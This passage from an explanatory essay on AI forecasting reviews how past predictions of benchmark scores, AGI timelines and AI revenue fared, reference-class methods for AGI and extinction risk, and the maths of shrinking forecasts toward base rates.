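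Superforecasters seem to have learned from their earlier errors. On two of these questions, they gave earlier dates or higher figures than the experts, the reverse of the 2022 pattern. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, they also raised their forecast of AI's impact on society by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did. A reader who still adjusts superforecasters' AI forecasts upward because of the 2022 results might be correcting an error the superforecasters have already fixed.

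### Todd's halfway forecasts

Todd scored his own predictions as well as other people's. In August 2025 he joined the panel and forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. The score was already 40% at the end of 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026. His forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was also far too low. But his forecast that the 80% time horizon would reach 6 hours by the end of 2026 appeared to be on track.

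Todd explains that AI had improved faster since 2024 than before, and that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend would last, so he often put his forecast about halfway between that trend and a return to the slower one. In effect, he shrank the recent trend toward the longer record with w = 0.5, which makes his forecasts close to a direct test of shrinkage. This was a reasonable response to a year of unusual data, but the faster trend continued and his forecasts were too low.

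He had also made a simpler mistake, whose correction did not involve reference classes. When a benchmark score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2% to 4% takes as long as going from 10% to 20%, but he had sometimes treated it like going from 10% to 12%. He had fixed both problems by the end of 2025, and he found his later forecasts more accurate.

His forecast that the leading AI companies would have annualized revenue of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. The superforecasters predicted $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic alone, and the two companies had passed that by July.

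### Company leaders and AI 2027

The heads of AI companies were the main exception to this pattern of caution. Todd found them slightly too optimistic. He thought readers would have done well if they had allowed 6 to 18 months for something the company heads expected in six months.

Forecasts of AI progress do worse when each one is scored as right or wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026, and only the prediction of a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad had come true. Three of the four misses came from company leaders. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk predicted that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that agents would join the workforce. The fourth miss was Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists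 obsolete.

The two records are compatible, because a prediction that comes true six months late is a miss in the ledger but a small error in Todd's record. The ledger also draws on the most publicized predictions, which are the most likely to be extreme. Both records support moving company leaders' predicted dates later, though more often by months than by decades.

*AI 2027* was more specific than most of these predictions, so the AI Futures Project could measure how far events had fallen behind it. In February 2026, the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* put progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at about 65% of the predicted pace. By August, Lifland and colleagues put it at 70–90%. At 80% of the predicted pace, a development the scenario placed 24 months after publication would arrive after 30 months. This is the same as shrinking the predicted progress toward no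 change with w = 0.8.

Some developments came sooner than the scenario predicted. Todd notes that it gave the largest AI company annualized revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. But as far as Lifland and colleagues could tell, the Chinese government had not merged the country's AI projects as predicted, and the leading American companies were less secure than the scenario supposed. The scenario's largest error was about how much public attention AI would receive, a mistake that participants in the AI Digest survey also made.

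The forecasters graded their own predictions, and in August they dropped some they had included before, so the rise from 65% may not mean that progress sped up. The scenario was also their single most likely path rather than their median. When a forecast has a long late tail, the most likely date is usually earlier than the median, so they should have expected events to run somewhat behind the scenario.

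The lesson from their own revisions is less certain. When they published the scenario, Lifland distrusted the model behind it and gave a median of 2030 for a superhuman coder, while the model's forecast was December 2028. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate. By November he and his colleagues expected an even more capable system, the superhuman AI researcher, in 2027. If they are right, shrinking the model's forecast made it worse, but until one of these systems arrives, we can only compare one forecast with another.

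Other forecasters became more cautious during 2025 and then less so. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* explains that training models on problems with checkable answers improved their performance on messier work less than AI companies had hoped. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), a forecaster lowered their estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to about 15%. But in 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* described several new models in a row that had exceeded expectations.

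In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August it moved again, to November 2027. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) reports that its author's January software forecasts for 2026 already seemed much too conservative a month later. Each revision may have been sensible given what people knew, but the large swings suggest that forecasters were reacting strongly to a few months of news.

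### A backtest on time horizons

METR's time horizons make it possible to test damping on AI directly. In March 2025, the best model could complete tasks that took a skilled person about an hour, with a 50% success rate, and this figure had been doubling about every seven months. Twenty months later, in November 2026, the raw trend gives:

1 hour × 2^(20/7) ≈ 7 hours

A forecaster could instead damp the growth rate, multiplying it by φ = 0.95 each month, so that each month adds 5% less growth than the one before. The 20 months then count as 0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95²⁰ ≈ 12.2 months of full growth, which gives 2^(12.2/7), or about 3 hours. This forecast would never exceed 6.6 hours, however far ahead it extended.

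The forecaster could also have chosen a faster trend, such as the steady or accelerating trend in the model behind *AI 2027*. The table compares both with the seven-month trend, with all three starting from one hour.

| Trend from March 2025 | Undamped forecast | Damped forecast, φ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 7 months | 7 hours | 3 hours |
| Growth rate halfway between this and the next row | 13 hours | 5 hours |
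| Doubling every 4.5 months | 22 hours | 7 hours |
| First doubling in 4.5 months, each later one 10% faster | 48 hours | Not calculated |

In November 2026 METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours. All the damped forecasts and the undamped seven-month trend were far too low. The reported figure fell between the projections of the steady 4.5-month trend and the accelerating one. Choosing the right trend mattered about as much as deciding whether to damp it.

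However, METR measured the 27 hours on a newer set of harder tasks with checkable answers, so the starting and final figures are not strictly comparable. The new tasks would have to inflate the result nearly fourfold for the raw seven-month forecast to have been right, and about eightfold for the damped forecast. Inflation on that scale is possible, since AI tends to do best on tasks with checkable answers.

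Both forecasts can be partly checked by starting from an earlier measurement. At an 80% success rate, the time horizon rose from about 15 minutes in the spring of 2025 to 3 hours and 6 minutes in May 2026. Over those 14 months, the raw seven-month doubling trend predicts a rise to one hour, and the damped trend predicts about 40 minutes. METR made a smaller revision to its tasks in between, but the result again suggests faster growth than either forecast.

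The test also makes damping look somewhat worse than it should, because a φ of 0.95 a month is severe enough to nearly halve the growth rate within a year. A forecaster who fitted φ to a trend this steady would have got a value close to 1. With φ = 0.99, the forecast is 6 hours, only slightly below the raw one. Light damping would have done little harm, but it wouldn't have corrected the more serious error of using a trend that was already too slow.

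### One period, many measurements

These results are weaker evidence than four independent results would be, because language models improved at all four tasks for largely the same reasons. Suppose someone had initially trusted the tournament's experts and its superforecasters equally on AI. The experts gave each of the four AI outcomes two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give odds of about 65 to 1 in the experts' favor. If the outcomes had a pairwise correlation of 0.8, they would count as about 1.2 independent results, and the odds would be closer to 3 to 1.

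The same problem affects almost all forecasting results since 2021. Companies spent far more on computing power, and then found that they could train models to reason. Anyone who expected these methods to keep working was right about dozens of measurements at once, and could be wrong about dozens at once if the methods stop working. The record is therefore good evidence that forecasters underestimated one long burst of progress, but it doesn't show how well they forecast when a burst ends.

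Benchmarks also measure something narrower than AGI, so a good record of predicting scores can't settle disputes about when AGI will arrive. Benchmark tasks usually come with clear instructions and quick feedback, unlike AI research and most office work. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected AI to outperform humans at every task only after 2030 predicted the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it sooner. Epoch AI points out that someone can agree with the optimists about next year's scores and still expect AGI to take decades, because they think the scores are weak evidence about the abilities AI still lacks.

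Most forecasters expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now, and Todd agrees that they were right. But people have adopted AI faster than the panel expected. Most panelists thought it would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. AI revenue has also exceeded even enthusiasts' forecasts. A forecaster would therefore have needed different corrections for what AI can do, how much people pay for it and how much it changes the economy.

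None of this helps much in judging forecasts of catastrophe. The closest evidence may be a question in the AI Digest survey about OpenAI's own risk ratings. The median participant gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from medium to high during 2025, and OpenAI did. So a dangerous ability can arrive sooner than people expect, but how likely someone is to use it to cause a disaster is a separate question.

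Participants' short-run accuracy had correlations close to zero with their long-run risk estimates, so it didn't identify the people to trust about extinction, as the tournament's organizers had hoped it would. With 169 people, a strong relationship would probably have been visible, although a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI overestimated how worried other people were and gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. Their short-run scores therefore can't show whether their long-run estimates need shrinking.

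The tournament's next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

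## What reference classes exist for AGI and for catastrophe, and what they imply

Forecasters can check a predicted benchmark score within a year or so, but nobody has yet seen AGI arrive or AI cause a catastrophe. Anyone who wants to shrink a forecast of either event toward a reference class has to use cases from other fields. People have tried classes ranging from unsolved mathematical conjectures to the large animals that died out after humans reached Australia. Some of these classes rule out a wide range of forecasts, while others mostly reproduce the opinion the forecaster started with.

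### Counting years of failure

The most obvious class for AGI is the history of AI research. Researchers usually date the field's beginning to a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and building AGI has been one of the field's central aims ever since. A forecaster can treat every year since then as a trial that could have produced AGI but didn't, as Davidson did in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy.

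Suppose each trial has the same unknown chance of success. After n failures, the simplest version of Davidson's rule gives this chance of at least one success in the next m trials:

m / (v + n + m)

Here v is the number of imaginary failures that the forecaster adds to the real ones to reflect how hard AGI looked before anyone tried to build it. On the first trial, when n = 0 and m = 1, the chance of success is 1/(v + 1). After k failures, real and imaginary, the chance of failing again is k/(k + 1). When we multiply these chances over the next m trials, the intermediate terms cancel, and the chance of failing every time is (v + n)/(v + n + m). The rule subtracts this from 1 to get the chance of at least one success.

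Seventy years have passed since 1956, so n = 70. Under Laplace's rule, v = 1 and the chance of AGI in the next ten years is 10/81, or about 12%. But v = 1 implies that the researchers at Dartmouth had a 50% chance of building AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Davidson thought this was far too high for such an ambitious project. He preferred a first-trial probability of about 1 in 300, which means v = 299 and, in 1956, an even chance that AGI would take more than 299 years. The chance for the next ten years is then 10/379, or about 3%.

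He arrived at 1 in 300 by looking at four reference classes. The last column of the table shows the rule's results for the ten years from 2026.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in the next ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious research field is trying to build, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 7.8% |
| The same class, cautious reading | 1/300 | 2.6% |
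| The same class, lower bound | 1/3,000 | 0.3% |
| Major technologies that researchers were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100 | Below 5.6% |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 4.8% |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 4.0% |

Davidson considered ambitious technologies the most relevant class. He listed 11 successful examples, which took a median of 75 years. A project of that length begun in 1956 would finish in 2031, but a list of successes leaves out unfinished and abandoned efforts, so he mostly relied on the cautious reading. He used the class of technologies under development in 2020 to check the method, which would be flawed if the same reasoning predicted that several world-changing technologies would arrive every decade.

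The conjectures have the best data, but Davidson thought they resembled AGI the least. AI has also started solving conjectures, so the past rate at which they were solved may be out of date. Davidson called all four arguments fairly weak and thought a reasonable person could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

Decades of failure lower an optimist's estimate much more than a skeptic's. With v = 1, the 70 failures cut the chance of success within ten years from 91% to 12%. With v = 999, they cut it only from 1.0% to 0.9%. Someone who gives AGI a 1% chance because researchers have been trying for 70 years is therefore relying mainly on a prior belief that AGI would probably take centuries.

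One could also start counting failed trials in 5000 BC, because people have arguably been trying to automate their work since ancient times. If every year counts equally, the chance of AGI between 2020 and 2036 is about 0.2%, almost regardless of the first-trial probability. But a year in the Bronze Age offered far less chance of building AGI than a recent one. When Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the period before 1956 counted as only 139 to 220 modern years. With a first-trial probability of 1 in 300, including that period lowered his estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to about 3%.

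### Counting research and computing power

A calendar year is a crude unit even after 1956, because the field has far more researchers and computing power than it used to. Davidson therefore tried two other definitions of a trial: a 1% increase in the total amount of AI research ever done, and a 1% increase in the computing power used to develop the largest AI system.

To set the first-trial probability for research, he assumed that a field growing at a normal rate should get the same answer as before. He took the normal rate to be 4.3% a year, the average growth in US research from 1930 to 2014. AI research seemed to be growing by about 11% a year, so one calendar year of it was worth about two and a half normal ones. The 64 years to 2020 become 159, and the 16 years to 2036 become 40:

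40 / (299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%

Counting calendar years gives 16/379, or 4.2%. Faster growth adds both past failures and future chances, but when v is large the extra failures matter less than the extra chances.

Computing power has grown faster still. Davidson estimated that the price of a computation fell by a factor of 100 billion between 1956 and 2020, while spending on the largest system rose from an assumed $1 to $4.6 million. Together, these changes doubled the computing power used for the largest system about 59 times. He expected another 11 doublings by 2036 if the largest training run then cost $100 million, or 21 if it cost $100 billion. Using a study of image recognition, he treated five doublings of computing power as equivalent to one doubling of research. This gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2036 at the higher level of spending and 7% at the lower level, though $100 million already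 looks too low for the largest training run.

He raised his central estimate for computing to 15% after considering how much computation the human brain and evolution had used. If AGI needs roughly as much computing power as a brain, researchers had little hope of building it before they could afford that much, so their earlier failures aren't evidence that it is hard.

| What counts as a trial | Low estimate for 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate |
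|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in research | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All three combined | 1% | 8% | 18% |

The combined estimates also allow for AGI being impossible. For 2100, the central estimate was 20%, with a range of 5% to 35%. These figures date from 2021. Davidson calculated that if AGI had not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 would fall to 4.6%. AGI didn't arrive, so 4.6% is the better figure to use now, and it is far below the AI Futures Project's estimates.

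### What the trials leave out

Davidson imagined someone who had gone into isolation in 1956 and had since heard only how much research and computing had gone into AI, and that AGI didn't exist yet. He asked what this person should believe about AGI. Because they wouldn't know about language models, benchmark scores or time horizons, they would give the same estimate whether the best AI in 2026 could solve famous mathematical problems or could barely play checkers. Davidson also left out AI researchers' opinions and estimates of how far the field had come, because he meant the result as a starting point that people would update with this other evidence.

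In 2021 he thought the missing evidence made his near-term figures too high, since the best AI was nowhere near AGI. That evidence probably now makes them too low. To get from 4.6% to 50%, a forecaster would need evidence about 21 times as likely if AGI is coming by 2036 as if it isn't. Progress since 2021 could plausibly be that strong, because AI would be less likely to be solving major open problems already if AGI were still many decades away. But forecasters can't get this ratio from the trials, and most of the disagreement about timelines is about how large it is.

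A reader commenting on *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, an explanation of the method, made a more basic objection. The reader argued that there was no clear-cut "first trial", so it makes no sense to give one a probability, let alone to base the probabilities for later years on it. The rule does have the odd result that 1956 is the most likely year for AGI to arrive.

Davidson tested how much the unrealistic first trial mattered by assuming that AGI required several independent achievements, which makes early success very unlikely, while keeping the chance of AGI within the first 100 years the same. His estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred, because probability moved from the early years to later ones. The model also included no information about how many achievements were left. So the unrealistic first trial distorts the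 estimate only modestly, and the choice of v matters far more.

Davidson suggested a good way to test his method in future work, by listing the technologies people in 1920 expected to be important and seeing how well the method would have predicted their arrival.

### Sudden jumps in technology

Forecasters who extend trends usually assume that progress will stay fairly smooth. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* looked for exceptions and measured each jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. According to AI Impacts, the first transatlantic telegraph cable in 1858 was a 2,085-year jump in the speed of sending a short message across the ocean.

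*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one jump of ten or more years' progress, and 15 had one of at least a century's. A random sample of trends would probably contain far fewer jumps, because the researchers looked for technologies that might have had them. Jumps are also hard to count, because a single invention can cause jumps in many trends, and one can always define more trends in which it does. Grace therefore emphasized the number of events, and found ten that clearly brought more than a century of progress at once.

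Ten events are enough to show that such jumps happen, but they don't help much in predicting a date, since nobody knows how many technologies one would have to examine to find ten more. The 53 technologies that Farmer and Lafond studied mostly improved at a steady pace with random shocks, and that pattern is a better starting point for forecasting a measure with a long record. Because jumps do happen, even a forecaster who thinks current trends lead to AGI only after several decades has reason to keep some probability on surprisingly early dates.

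### Changes in the rate of growth

Robin Hanson's reference class of past transitions to faster growth can roughly suggest when the next one might come, but the estimate depends almost entirely on how one measures time.

If we leave out animal brains and assume that the hunting era began about 2 million years ago, farming about 10,000 years ago and industry in about 1750, there have been two transitions in 2 million years. That implies about a 0.001% chance of another per decade. Counting doublings instead of years gives a much higher chance. At Hanson's growth rates, the hunting population doubled about nine times before farming began, and the farming economy doubled about 11 times before industry began. The modern economy has doubled about eight times since 1900. That makes two transitions in 28 doublings. A decade now contains two-thirds of a doubling, so the chance per decade is about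 5%.

Doublings are probably the better unit, for the same reason that Davidson gave little weight to years in the ancient world. But it is hard to trust a class of two events when changing the units multiplies the answer by about 5,000. The next transition also needn't involve AGI. Davidson had already used the history of transformative developments to get his limit of 1 in 130, so a forecaster who cites both his estimate and Hanson's class is partly using the same evidence twice.

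### Extinct species and threatening inventions

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zachary Freitas-Groff collected reference classes for disaster to estimate how likely superhuman AGI is to cause human extinction and what share of humanity's resources it might come to control. The table gives the results for extinction within 50 years.

| Reference class | Lowest estimate | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
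|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species lost to a newly capable one | 0% | 67% | 6.69% | 0.524% |
| Known threats of human extinction | 0% | 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |
| Inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.33% | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Accidents with AI so far | 0% | 0.104% | 0.072% | 0.139% |
| Serious defects in products | Almost 0% | 58.5% | 2.29% | 0.065% |

Both means are weighted. The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average, so a few high estimates can dominate it. Freitas-Groff calculated the geometric mean from odds, which gives very low estimates much more influence. For estimates of 50% and 0.05%, the arithmetic mean is about 25% and the geometric mean is about 2%. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Freitas-Groff replaced each zero with the next-lowest estimate.

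The weights come from judgment. Within a class, all estimates started with equal weight, and those that largely duplicated another lost some. A few gained or lost weight because the comparison seemed especially good or bad. Among the classes, displaced species got the most weight, followed by known extinction threats, and the rest got far less. This ranking has a large effect because the arithmetic mean for species is more than 1,000 times the mean for known threats.

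Averaging all the classes gave 3.75% with the arithmetic mean and 0.03% with the geometric mean, a difference of more than a factor of 100. Freitas-Groff called the work rough, and it contains some inconsistencies. For example, the geometric mean for the class of AI accidents is higher than the highest estimate, which can't be right.

The species class has the widest range of estimates, and people most often have it in mind when they worry about AI. After humans arrived, about 67% of the genera of large animals and about half of the species died out. If humans are to AGI as those animals were to humans, the risk is very high. But Freitas-Groff also considered intelligent species other than humans. Of the eight species of great ape, only humans had driven another species to extinction, as far as Freitas-Groff knew. Dividing the 50% species loss by eight gives about 6% for a typical great ape,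 and dividing it by the 450 species of primate gives 0.1%. The estimate of zero comes from plant-eating mammals that people brought to islands, which had no measurable effect on the number of bird species lost.

The same extinctions therefore yield estimates anywhere from 0.1% to 50%, depending on whether AGI would resemble humans in particular or any clever primate. That is close to the original question of how dangerous AGI would be. The extinctions are also weaker evidence than they seem. The hundreds of species that disappeared all faced the same newcomer, humans, so for this purpose they are nearly a single case.

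Freitas-Groff also had to decide how quickly AGI would act. If it acted at the pace of a biological species, it would cause almost no extinctions in 50 years. If its speed depended on computation, it could do in that time everything humans have done to other animals so far. The survey averaged the two possibilities.

This class could be useful even to someone who distrusts the percentages. Humans seem to have wiped out 62–80% of large animals in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, but only 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals may have coped better because they had longer to adapt. If so, a sudden jump in AI's abilities would be more dangerous than gradual progress to the same level, though this again relies on a comparison with one species.

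For past inventions, Freitas-Groff counted those that people at the time might reasonably have feared would end humanity. None did. Under a standard prior that treats success and failure alike, the chance that the next such invention causes extinction is:

1 / (2 + 2n)

Here n is the number of harmless inventions so far. The table's highest estimate, 6.33%, comes from counting about seven inventions, and the lowest, 0.61%, comes from counting about 81. Since no invention has caused extinction, the result depends only on the prior and on how many inventions the forecaster considers threatening. Freitas-Groff suggested treating the result as an upper limit.

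Freitas-Groff found at most a few dozen incidents in which AI systems had killed people, and fewer than ten by a more reasonable count. Estimating the chance of 8 billion deaths from these incidents requires fitting a curve to their death tolls and extending it far beyond the data. A normal distribution gives a chance of practically zero, while a Pareto distribution, in which extreme events are much more common, gives up to about 1 in 10,000 a year. Neither curve fits the data well. Product defects are no better a guide, because the estimate depends on what counts as a defect. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within 50 years, but a recall is a poor comparison for extinction.

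The survey's estimates of how much AGI would control are much higher, averaging about 16–26% of humanity's resources. People use about half of the world's habitable land, for example, and companies and governments hold most of its assets. Transformation, unlike extinction, has also happened before. About 18% of the inventions that might have transformed the world did so, or 1% if one counts every major invention. These classes therefore make it far more plausible that AGI would take over much of what people now run than that it would kill everyone. Whether such a takeover would be a catastrophe depends on what the AGI did with its power.

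### Is the base rate of human extinction zero?

A record without extinctions doesn't show that the risk is zero. If the risk had been a constant 0.1% per century, *Homo sapiens* would have had about a 5% chance of surviving its roughly 3,000 centuries. A risk much higher than 0.1% is hard to believe, but a risk of 0.01% would have left a 74% chance of survival, so we can't distinguish it from zero using the record.

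The record is much less reassuring about newer dangers. People have lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years, and they would have had about a 5% chance of surviving that long even if the annual extinction risk had been 3.6%. There is no such record for superhuman AI.

The record is also biased because only survivors can look at it. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this effect the *anthropic shadow*. Suppose a certain kind of disaster strikes 50 of 100 inhabited planets and kills everyone on 45 of them. People on the remaining 55 planets would find such a disaster in the past of only five, so they would estimate its frequency at 9% instead of 50%. If the disaster had killed everyone on every planet it struck, the people on the other planets would find no trace of it and might conclude that it never happens.

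It is less clear how survivors should correct for this. Suppose there are 100 safe planets, where every population survives, and 100 dangerous planets, where only ten populations survive. One survivor might reason that 100 of the 110 surviving populations are on safe planets, so survival is fairly good evidence of safety. Another might reply that they could never have observed their own extinction, so their survival is no evidence either way. Philosophers disagree about who is right, and the answer affects how much human history should reassure us.

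For natural risks, we can partly avoid the problem by looking at other species, whose extinctions we can observe. Freitas-Groff lists Toby Ord's estimates of extinction risk per century based on how long other species survived, which are about 0.05% for Neanderthals, 0.006% for *Homo erectus* and 0.01% for a typical mammal species. Ord's best guess from the survival of *Homo sapiens* has a midpoint of 0.025%, which is in the same range. The anthropic shadow therefore probably hasn't hidden a large natural risk, although disasters that would have stopped humans from evolving could still be missing from the record.

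These figures put an upper bound on the risk from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes, but not on the risk from AI, because Neanderthals and nearly all generations of *Homo sapiens* lived without AI. Shrinking an AI risk estimate toward 0.01% per century assumes that AI belongs in the same class as natural disasters, and the long record can't support that assumption.

Freitas-Groff also considered a broader class that includes bioterrorism, nuclear war and other human-made dangers. AGI might be worse than any of them because killing every last person by accident is difficult, and something that pursues a goal could be more thorough. On the other hand, we know that large asteroids have caused mass extinctions, while the belief that AGI is dangerous still rests largely on argument.

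### Which classes could change someone's mind

A reference class is informative if looking at it brings people with different opinions closer to agreement. Suppose one person thinks a threatening invention has a 50% chance of causing extinction, another thinks the chance is 0.1%, and both apply Davidson's rule to past inventions.

| Harmless inventions so far | Estimate of the person who began at 50% | Estimate of the person who began at 0.1% |
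|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 7 | 11% | 0.099% |
| 81 | 1.2% | 0.093% |

The record of earlier inventions that didn't cause extinction should lower a pessimist's estimate of the risk a lot and an optimist's very little. The years without AGI likewise count more against short timelines than long ones. A record in which something has never happened can show that a high estimate of its probability needs special support, but not that a low estimate is too low. It is a fair reply to someone who expects extinction merely because AI is new and powerful, but a weaker one to someone who can explain why AI differs from the earlier inventions. It also doesn't help decide whether the skeptics' 0.12% is more accurate than 1%.

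To rule out very low estimates, forecasters need a reference class in which the event has sometimes happened. Ambitious technologies are such a class for AGI. Research fields have often achieved their central aims within a century or so, so it would be strange to give AGI almost no chance of arriving by 2100. The class is much less useful for choosing between 2030 and 2060, because these technologies took very different lengths of time to develop and AI's recent progress is better evidence about the next few years.

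The only such class for extinction is displaced species. One clear case of a newly capable species destroying many others is enough to make a one-in-a-million estimate of the risk from superhuman AGI hard to defend. We can't use it to decide between 0.5% and 7%, because those figures differ mainly in how Freitas-Groff averaged the estimates.

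## How far an estimate would move, and on what scale

Freitas-Groff's reference classes gave an extinction risk of 3.75% with one kind of average and 0.03% with another. Shrinking a forecast involves a similar choice. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 80%, and a reader who thinks the base rate is 1% gives the two figures equal weight. Averaging the probabilities gives about 40%, while averaging their log odds gives about 17%. Each result is halfway between the two figures on its own scale, so the reader has to choose a scale as well as a weight.

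### Probabilities or log odds

A probability of 80% means odds of 4 to 1, and 1% means odds of 1 to 99. Averaging the logarithms of these odds is the same as multiplying the odds together and taking the square root:

√(4 × 1/99) ≈ 0.20

Odds of 0.20 to 1 equal a probability of about 17%. On the log-odds scale, a tenfold increase in the odds is always the same distance, whether it moves an estimate from 1% to 9% or from 50% to 91%. On the probability scale, the second move is five times as large as the first.

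| Weight on the 80% forecast | Average of probabilities | Average of log odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 72% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 64% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 40% | 17% |
| 0.2 | 17% | 3% |

Two readers can arrive at the same 17% even though one trusts the forecaster much more than the other, if they average on different scales. The base rate also matters far more on the log-odds scale. If it is 0.01% instead of 1%, averaging probabilities with equal weights still gives 40%, but averaging log odds gives only 2%.

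The right scale depends on why the reader doubts the forecast. Averaging probabilities makes sense if the forecaster's argument is either entirely right or worthless, and the base rate applies if it is worthless. If the argument is sound but the forecaster has overstated its strength, it makes sense to average log odds instead. To get from 1% to 80%, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 400 times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. Going halfway on the log-odds scale reduces that factor to its square root, about 20. This would be exactly right if the forecaster had one argument worth a factor of 20 and counted it twice.

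*Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the first method for combining experts' opinions. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50% to a different event and 25% to each of the other two. Each event should then get a third, and averaging the probabilities gives that result. Averaging the log odds gives each event 32.5%, for a total of only about 97%. Scaling up the three figures so that they total 100% would make the answer for one event depend on whether anyone had asked about the other two.

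Log odds also have no upper or lower limit, so one careless source can dominate the result. If one expert says 10% and another says one in a billion, the average of the probabilities is 5%, but averaging the log odds gives about 0.001%. Someone deciding whether to prepare for the event should probably give more weight than that to the chance that the first expert is right.

One reader of the essay replied with an example in which nine people say a lottery ticket has a one-in-100-million chance of winning and a tenth says one in ten. Averaging the probabilities gives about 1%, which would make the ticket look like a bargain. Another reader imagined asking ten people how likely they are to catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence. Nine estimate a tiny chance from the length of the sequence, while the tenth looks it up and finds that every known variant of the Covid-19 virus contains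 it. Although the numbers are the same in both examples, the tenth person's estimate is foolish in the lottery example and the only one worth using in the virus example.

Other replies cited results from Metaculus, where averaging log odds has usually beaten averaging probabilities on yes-or-no questions. Those results are a good reason to use log odds when combining forecasts from people who have each considered the evidence, but a weaker reason to use them when shrinking a forecast toward a base rate, which doesn't account for the details of the case. Also, few of the questions with known answers concern anything as rare as extinction.

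### Moving a date and widening the range

Suppose a forecaster's median for AGI is 2 years away and a reference class suggests 40 years. The ordinary average is 21 years. The geometric average, which treats every doubling of the wait as the same distance, is √(2 × 40), or about 9 years. Averaging the speeds of progress that the two figures imply gives slightly less than 4 years. Counting from the end of 2026, the three answers are 2047, 2035 and 2030.

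The geometric average of two waiting times depends on today's date. Averaging this way seems natural because someone who expects a wait of 40 years can easily be wrong by 10 years, while someone who expects 2 years usually can't. But if a year passes and both forecasters keep their dates, the waits become 1 and 39 years, and the geometric average falls from about 9 years to about 6. This moves the combined date from late 2035 to early 2034.

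All three averages move the forecast by replacing one central date with another. A reader could instead widen it by giving half the probability to the original forecast and half to the reference-class forecast. The first forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance of arriving within two years, so the combined forecast gives it at least a 25% chance, however late the reference-class forecast puts AGI.

The table compares the two approaches under the simplifying assumption that, within each forecast, AGI has the same chance of arriving every year. The mixture combines the first two rows.

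| Forecast | Median wait | Chance within 2 years | Chance of taking over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster | 2 years | 50% | Almost 0 |
| Reference class | 40 years | 3% | 50% |
| Moved to the geometric average | 9 years | 14% | 5% |
| Moved to the ordinary average | 21 years | 6% | 27% |
| Half-and-half mixture | 6.5 years | 27% | 25% |

The mixture has an earlier median than either moved forecast, but its probability of a wait longer than 40 years is about five times that of the geometric average. The median is also a poor summary of the mixture. If the forecaster were sure that AGI would take one to three years, and the reference class ran only from 30 to 50 years, any wait between 3 and 30 years would be a median of the mixture. A forecast moved to 21 years would then concentrate on dates outside both ranges.

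The formula for w narrows a forecast as well as moving it, because it treats the forecast and the reference class as two imperfect measurements of the same date. In the earlier example, the forecast is 2028 and the class average is 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. Combining them gives 2044 with a standard deviation of 7 years. But if both original standard deviations were right, a gap of 32 years or more would occur only about 2% of the time. Such a large gap suggests that one source is much less reliable than it appears, so it is safer to widen the forecast than to settle on a date in the middle.

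### When the model may be wrong

A very low estimate needs an allowance for error too. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated risk assumes that the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a model puts the risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong, and the risk is 1% if it is. The total risk is then 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01, or about one in ten thousand. That is about 100 times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. In an example from Ord and his co-authors, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, with a one-in-a-thousand risk if there was one, raised a reported risk of one in a billion to one in a million.

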